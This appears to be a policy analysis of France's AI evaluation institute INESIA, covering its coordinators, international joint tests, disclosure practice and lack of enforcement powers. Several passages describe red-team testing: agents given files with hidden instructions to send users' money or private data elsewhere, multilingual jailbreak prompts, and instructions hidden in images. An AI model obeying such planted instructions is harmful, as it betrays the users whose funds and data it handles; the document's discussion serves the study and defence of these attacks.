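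The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The SGDSN apparently published its February 2026 statement, which suggests that the SGDSN now handles at least some of the relationship. Both coordinators have reasons to want France's seat. The SGDSN can learn about dangerous abilities that other countries find in new models, while the DGE can promote test methods that French companies can meet. It is unclear which of them speaks for France when the members discuss a joint position.

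The technical work may matter more than who holds the seat. The network cannot bind its members, and much of its value comes from joint tests and shared methods. ANSSI, LNE or Inria can contribute to these directly, as long as they don't give partners conflicting French positions.

Germany is a harder case, because each part of INESIA has its own contacts there. ANSSI works with the German cybersecurity authority, which co-signed the English version of ANSSI's analysis of AI risks. The DGE deals with the German economy ministry. According to IMT, a French group of engineering and management schools, the DGE's head, Thomas Courbe, and a senior official from that ministry together received a Franco-German report on industrial AI. Inria had led the work with IMT and the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The SGDSN consulted Germany closely on the 2025 defence review, but Romatet-Espagne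 told the Assemblée nationale in May 2026 that it was still trying to build the close cooperation on hybrid threats with Germany that it had with the United Kingdom.

Briand told the same hearing that Germany's interior ministry seemed to be taking the lead on hybrid threats, whereas in France the SGDSN brings the ministries together. The SGDSN and the DGE may therefore have different ministries as their natural partners in Berlin. Germany has also had a separate digital ministry since 2025, so an agreement on AI safety could involve any of the three ministries.

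France and Germany reached such an agreement in July 2026, but it is not clear which French bodies signed it or what each agreed to do. INESIA could not have signed a binding agreement itself, but under French practice other bodies could have. The signatory of a formal agreement between governments needs authority from the foreign ministry. A ministry can sign a more limited administrative arrangement on a subject within its own remit, and Inria or LNE could sign a research agreement with a German institute.

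A promise by the economy ministry would not by itself oblige the SGDSN to share ANSSI's findings with German testers, and a research agreement signed by Inria would cover only Inria's own work. The agreement would give Germany access to everything INESIA does only if both coordinators supported it and the members that hold the relevant data took part.

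## What follows from joining a security department to an economic one?

The SGDSN can tell INESIA's testers what attackers are trying to do, and the DGE can tell them what companies are building and buying. But the two departments may want different things from the same test. The SGDSN may prefer to keep a result quiet, and the DGE may not want to embarrass a French company. There is little public evidence that either has happened. France has taken part in at least one evaluation of a French model, but the published report omits that model's score.

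### What each department can bring

The SGDSN and ANSSI have access to classified information about threats, which should make tests more realistic. If intelligence officers learned that a criminal group was using language models to attack a particular kind of hospital software, ANSSI could check whether a new model makes that attack easier, which a public test might miss. But staff at Inria or LNE could read the intelligence only if they had a security clearance and a need to know. Otherwise ANSSI would have to design the test alone, and its partners could not fully judge whether it was realistic.

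The DGE brings contacts with the firms and regulators that would use INESIA's results. These contacts matter because INESIA depends on developers' goodwill. A company may be more willing to show an unfinished model to officials who deal with industry than to the department that protects defence secrets, though it would presumably realise that both could see the results.

The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 showed why a government might want both departments involved. Anthropic, its American developer, gave the model only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Campus Cyber (2026), a French hub for cybersecurity companies and public bodies, judged that the jump in performance was probably real, pending an independent European check. It also argued that neither technical teams nor political leaders could meet the challenge alone. For INESIA to do such a check,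 someone would have to negotiate access with Anthropic, ANSSI would have to decide which attacks to try, and the government would have to warn the companies most at risk. It is unclear whether INESIA ever had access to Mythos.

The international network's joint test of AI agents is a better-documented example of work useful to both departments. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the testers looked for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats. In the part on fraud and leaks, some requests were openly harmful, while others were harmless but required the agent to read a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to someone else. The tools were simulated, so a mistake could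 not hurt anyone.

France supplied 13 of the fraud tasks, taken from AgentDojo, a public environment for testing attacks that use hidden instructions. Like South Korea, it also ran its own variations of the experiment. The report credits the tasks to "France AISI", which presumably means INESIA. A bank that wants to buy an AI agent and an agency that defends the state's networks both need to know whether hidden instructions can fool the agent.

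### Secrecy and publication

A detailed account of how testers got round a model's safeguards could also help attackers. The developer may need several weeks to repair the flaw, and it will be less willing to offer early access next time if the testers publish at once. These are good reasons to delay publication, and they apply to any institute that tests advanced models.

But secrecy can also protect a bad product, and it prevents other researchers from finding mistakes in the test. The usual compromise in cybersecurity is to give the developer a fixed period to repair the flaw, then publish the finding without the steps needed to repeat the attack. This works best if the testers set the deadline beforehand, since someone can always find a reason to delay another month. Having two coordinators adds the risk that each has its own reasons for waiting.

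The SGDSN's side of INESIA publishes quickly when it sees a reason to. By 4 December 2026, ANSSI had issued a public notice on what recent AI advances in mathematics meant for cryptography, days after the research it discussed had appeared. This fits Nicolas Roche's call for more openness about threats. But ANSSI was commenting on work others had already made public, which is easier than disclosing a weakness its own staff have found. It also published the notice under its own name, not INESIA's.

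The network has published more about the methods of its joint tests than about the products tested. Seah and colleagues explain their tasks, scoring rules and limitations at length but identify the models only by letters. They say the exercise was mainly meant to improve test methods, and that the results were secondary.

Boursorama reported INESIA's first publications on 7 December 2026. The most useful things to look for in them are whether INESIA names the models tested and the member that did each test, and whether it states what it left out. France wants to gain influence in AI security, which favours openness, because other governments cannot adopt a French test method they cannot read and are unlikely to trust results they cannot check.

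### Promoting French companies and testing them

The DGE's job is to help French firms grow, and a bad test result could make a firm lose customers. INESIA might therefore test foreign models more harshly than French ones, or avoid testing French ones at all.

The network tested Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral AI, together with Google's Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the exercise and France took part. The testers gave the models about 700 prompts, translated in full or in part from English into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another model judged the answers, and people in the participating institutes then checked its judgements.

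The safeguards generally worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, but stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaking. French and English were the only languages in which the models never mixed in words from another language.

Vij and colleagues name the two models, one from Mistral and one from Google, but do not say which scores belong to which. There is no sign that France asked for this, and there were technical reasons for caution, since most results came from a single run and few people checked the answers in each language. Even so, a hospital or ministry choosing between the two models would learn little from the report. The models in the later test of agents are not named at all, so readers cannot tell whether any of them was French.

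Private testers have been less discreet. Euronews' *Mistral AI models 60 times more prone to generate child sexual exploitation* (May 2025) reported on tests by Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security products. Enkrypt also found that two Mistral models were 18 to 40 times more likely than competing models to give dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information. The testers hid their instructions in images. Enkrypt had a commercial interest in alarming results, and the models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about Mistral's current products. A public institute could usefully check such claims, and its findings would be more believable if it had a record of publishing both good and bad results about French firms.

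The French state is now also a large customer for AI tools. David Amiel, the minister for public action and public accounts, told Imperatrice (2026), in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, that the state began giving all its staff several AI tools on 16 June 2026. It barred them from services such as ChatGPT, to protect sensitive data, and required them to use a French model. This makes a bad test result more embarrassing for the government, but also gives it a much stronger reason to want an honest test, because its own data would be at risk if the model were unsafe.

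A supporter of the joint design could add that testing often helps promotion. French companies would find it easier to sell AI to hospitals or banks if buyers trusted the tests, and buyers would soon stop trusting a test that nobody ever fails. This argument is good over several years but weaker in the week before a large contract or a fundraising round, when an official may be tempted to postpone a bad result.

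The security side can also have reasons to want a French supplier to succeed, so the conflict is not simply between the DGE and the SGDSN. ANSSI told an Assemblée nationale inquiry that it contributed to industrial policy, though this was not its primary mission. It also listed the state's freedom to choose its critical technologies among the issues raised by digital dependence. INESIA could reduce the risk of favouritism by publishing how it chooses models and giving French and foreign ones the same tests.

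### Government steering and independent judgement

Neither coordinator is independent of the government, which has some advantages. Ministers can act on a finding quickly, officials can share secrets with the testers, and an elected government answers for the institute's priorities. Ministries might feel free to ignore reports from a fully independent body, even excellent ones.

A government that supports AI investment, buys AI tools and wants influence abroad has an interest in the test results. Its officials could affect the outcome without changing a score, by choosing an easier test, publishing only part of the results or leaving a model untested. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these choices from ordinary scientific judgement.

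Campus Cyber wanted an independent check of Anthropic's model Mythos. INESIA is independent of Anthropic and the American government, so it could provide a useful second opinion on an American model. It would have more trouble convincing foreign readers of its independence when testing a model that French civil servants have to use.

INESIA's network structure gives some protection against the suppression of results. Inria and LNE have their own management, and a researcher at Inria can normally publish work that the coordinators did not order. A result that several members already knew about would be hard to hide. But these safeguards come from the members' own rules and habits, and they would not help much if ANSSI ran a sensitive test alone.

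Parliament could provide another check through OPECST, its office for evaluating scientific and technological choices, which includes members of both houses. OPECST reported on AI in late 2024 and held a public hearing on it on 2 April 2026, recorded in its *Où va l'IA* (2026). The office could ask INESIA each year which models it had tested, which results it had withheld and why. In closed sessions, the coordinators could answer questions about secret work.

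### Has the balance moved towards security?

Officials seem to present INESIA as part of the state's security strategy. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee, a speaker listed the institute's own roadmap among "nos grandes stratégies" ("our major strategies"), along with the strategic defence review, the space strategy and the cybersecurity strategy. The state had updated these strategies in 2025 at the request of the President and the Prime Minister. INESIA's roadmap is probably the "feuille de route 2026-2027" that José Gonzalez mentioned to the defence committee in May 2026.

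Such a list partly reflects who is speaking. The speaker was discussing hybrid threats and foreign manipulation, and a DGE official at a hearing on industry might have placed the same roadmap beside France 2030. Still, the government treats a small network's plans as a national strategy, listed here alongside defence policies.

The national strategy against foreign information manipulation, published in February 2026, includes work for INESIA under its seventh objective. Only one of INESIA's two coordinators, SGDSN, leads the strategy. According to SGDSN's *Stratégie nationale de lutte contre les manipulations de l’information*, the department coordinates the strategy under the Prime Minister's authority and relies on Viginum to analyse the threat. The strategy also aims to involve digital platforms and AI services in protecting public debate.

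The SGDSN will probably still need the economic side to do this work. Viginum can recognise a foreign campaign, but it may need PEReN, which the DGE administers, to work out whether a recommendation system is making the campaign more visible. It may also need Inria to measure how easily a language model repeats the campaign's claims.

The technical work looks more balanced than the strategies. The joint tests covered ordinary crime, privacy and copyright as well as cyberattacks, and Inria's evaluation programme covers reliability as well as security. Security seems to have gained most in political attention, but it is less clear that it has come to dominate the testing.

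### Can INESIA compel a company?

INESIA cannot compel a company to do anything. It can test only what a developer provides, what anyone can download or buy, or what a body with legal powers passes on to it. Boursorama called it France's "institut national de surveillance", which could wrongly suggest that it supervises companies.

INESIA's work is separate from enforcing the AI Act, which the European Commission does for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, fine developers and evaluate models, with help from independent experts it appoints. Someone from an INESIA member could be one of those experts, but would then be using the Commission's powers, not INESIA's.

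The AI Office also does research on testing. In July 2025 it was one of three members of the international network that ran the cybersecurity tests of agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The Office thus combines evaluation and enforcement, whereas France separates them. The French arrangement may encourage companies to cooperate, since INESIA cannot fine them for what it finds, though they may still worry that it will share its findings with a body that can.

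National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules for other AI systems, including high-risk ones. The French government's plan of September 2025 divided this work among existing regulators. The DGCCRF, the economy ministry's directorate for consumer protection and fraud control, would be the main coordinator, and ANSSI and PEReN would provide technical expertise. A regulator could therefore obtain a company's documents under the Act and ask a member of INESIA to help analyse them. The regulator would still decide whether the company had broken the law.

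Some members have powers of their own, but these are narrow. A law of August 2023 requires software publishers to tell ANSSI about significant vulnerabilities in their products, and lets ANSSI order them to inform users. The law might cover a flaw that let strangers read a chatbot's conversations, but probably not a model that worked as intended and was dangerously good at hacking.

The state could get further as a customer, by refusing to buy an AI tool unless the supplier let INESIA's members test it before each major update. This would need no new law, and it would apply first to the French supplier whose model civil servants now have to use. It would not affect a foreign developer that did not sell to the French state.

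### The national authority announced in April 2026

On 30 April 2026 the Prime Minister announced a national authority for digital affairs and AI. The announcement alone did not change INESIA's position or give anyone new powers over companies, which would require a law or decree defining the authority's remit.

Calling such a body an "authority" would not determine how independent it is. ANSSI, for example, is officially the national authority for the security of information systems, but it works under the SGDSN.

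The effect on INESIA would depend on the authority's job. If it ran the state's own digital services, it could become an important client for INESIA's tests. If it enforced the AI Act, it would need technical help from INESIA's members, much as existing regulators do. The largest change would come if the government asked it to coordinate INESIA in place of the SGDSN and the DGE. The Prime Minister could probably do this without asking parliament, since no law fixes the present arrangement. Moving ANSSI or PEReN, however, would require amending their decrees.
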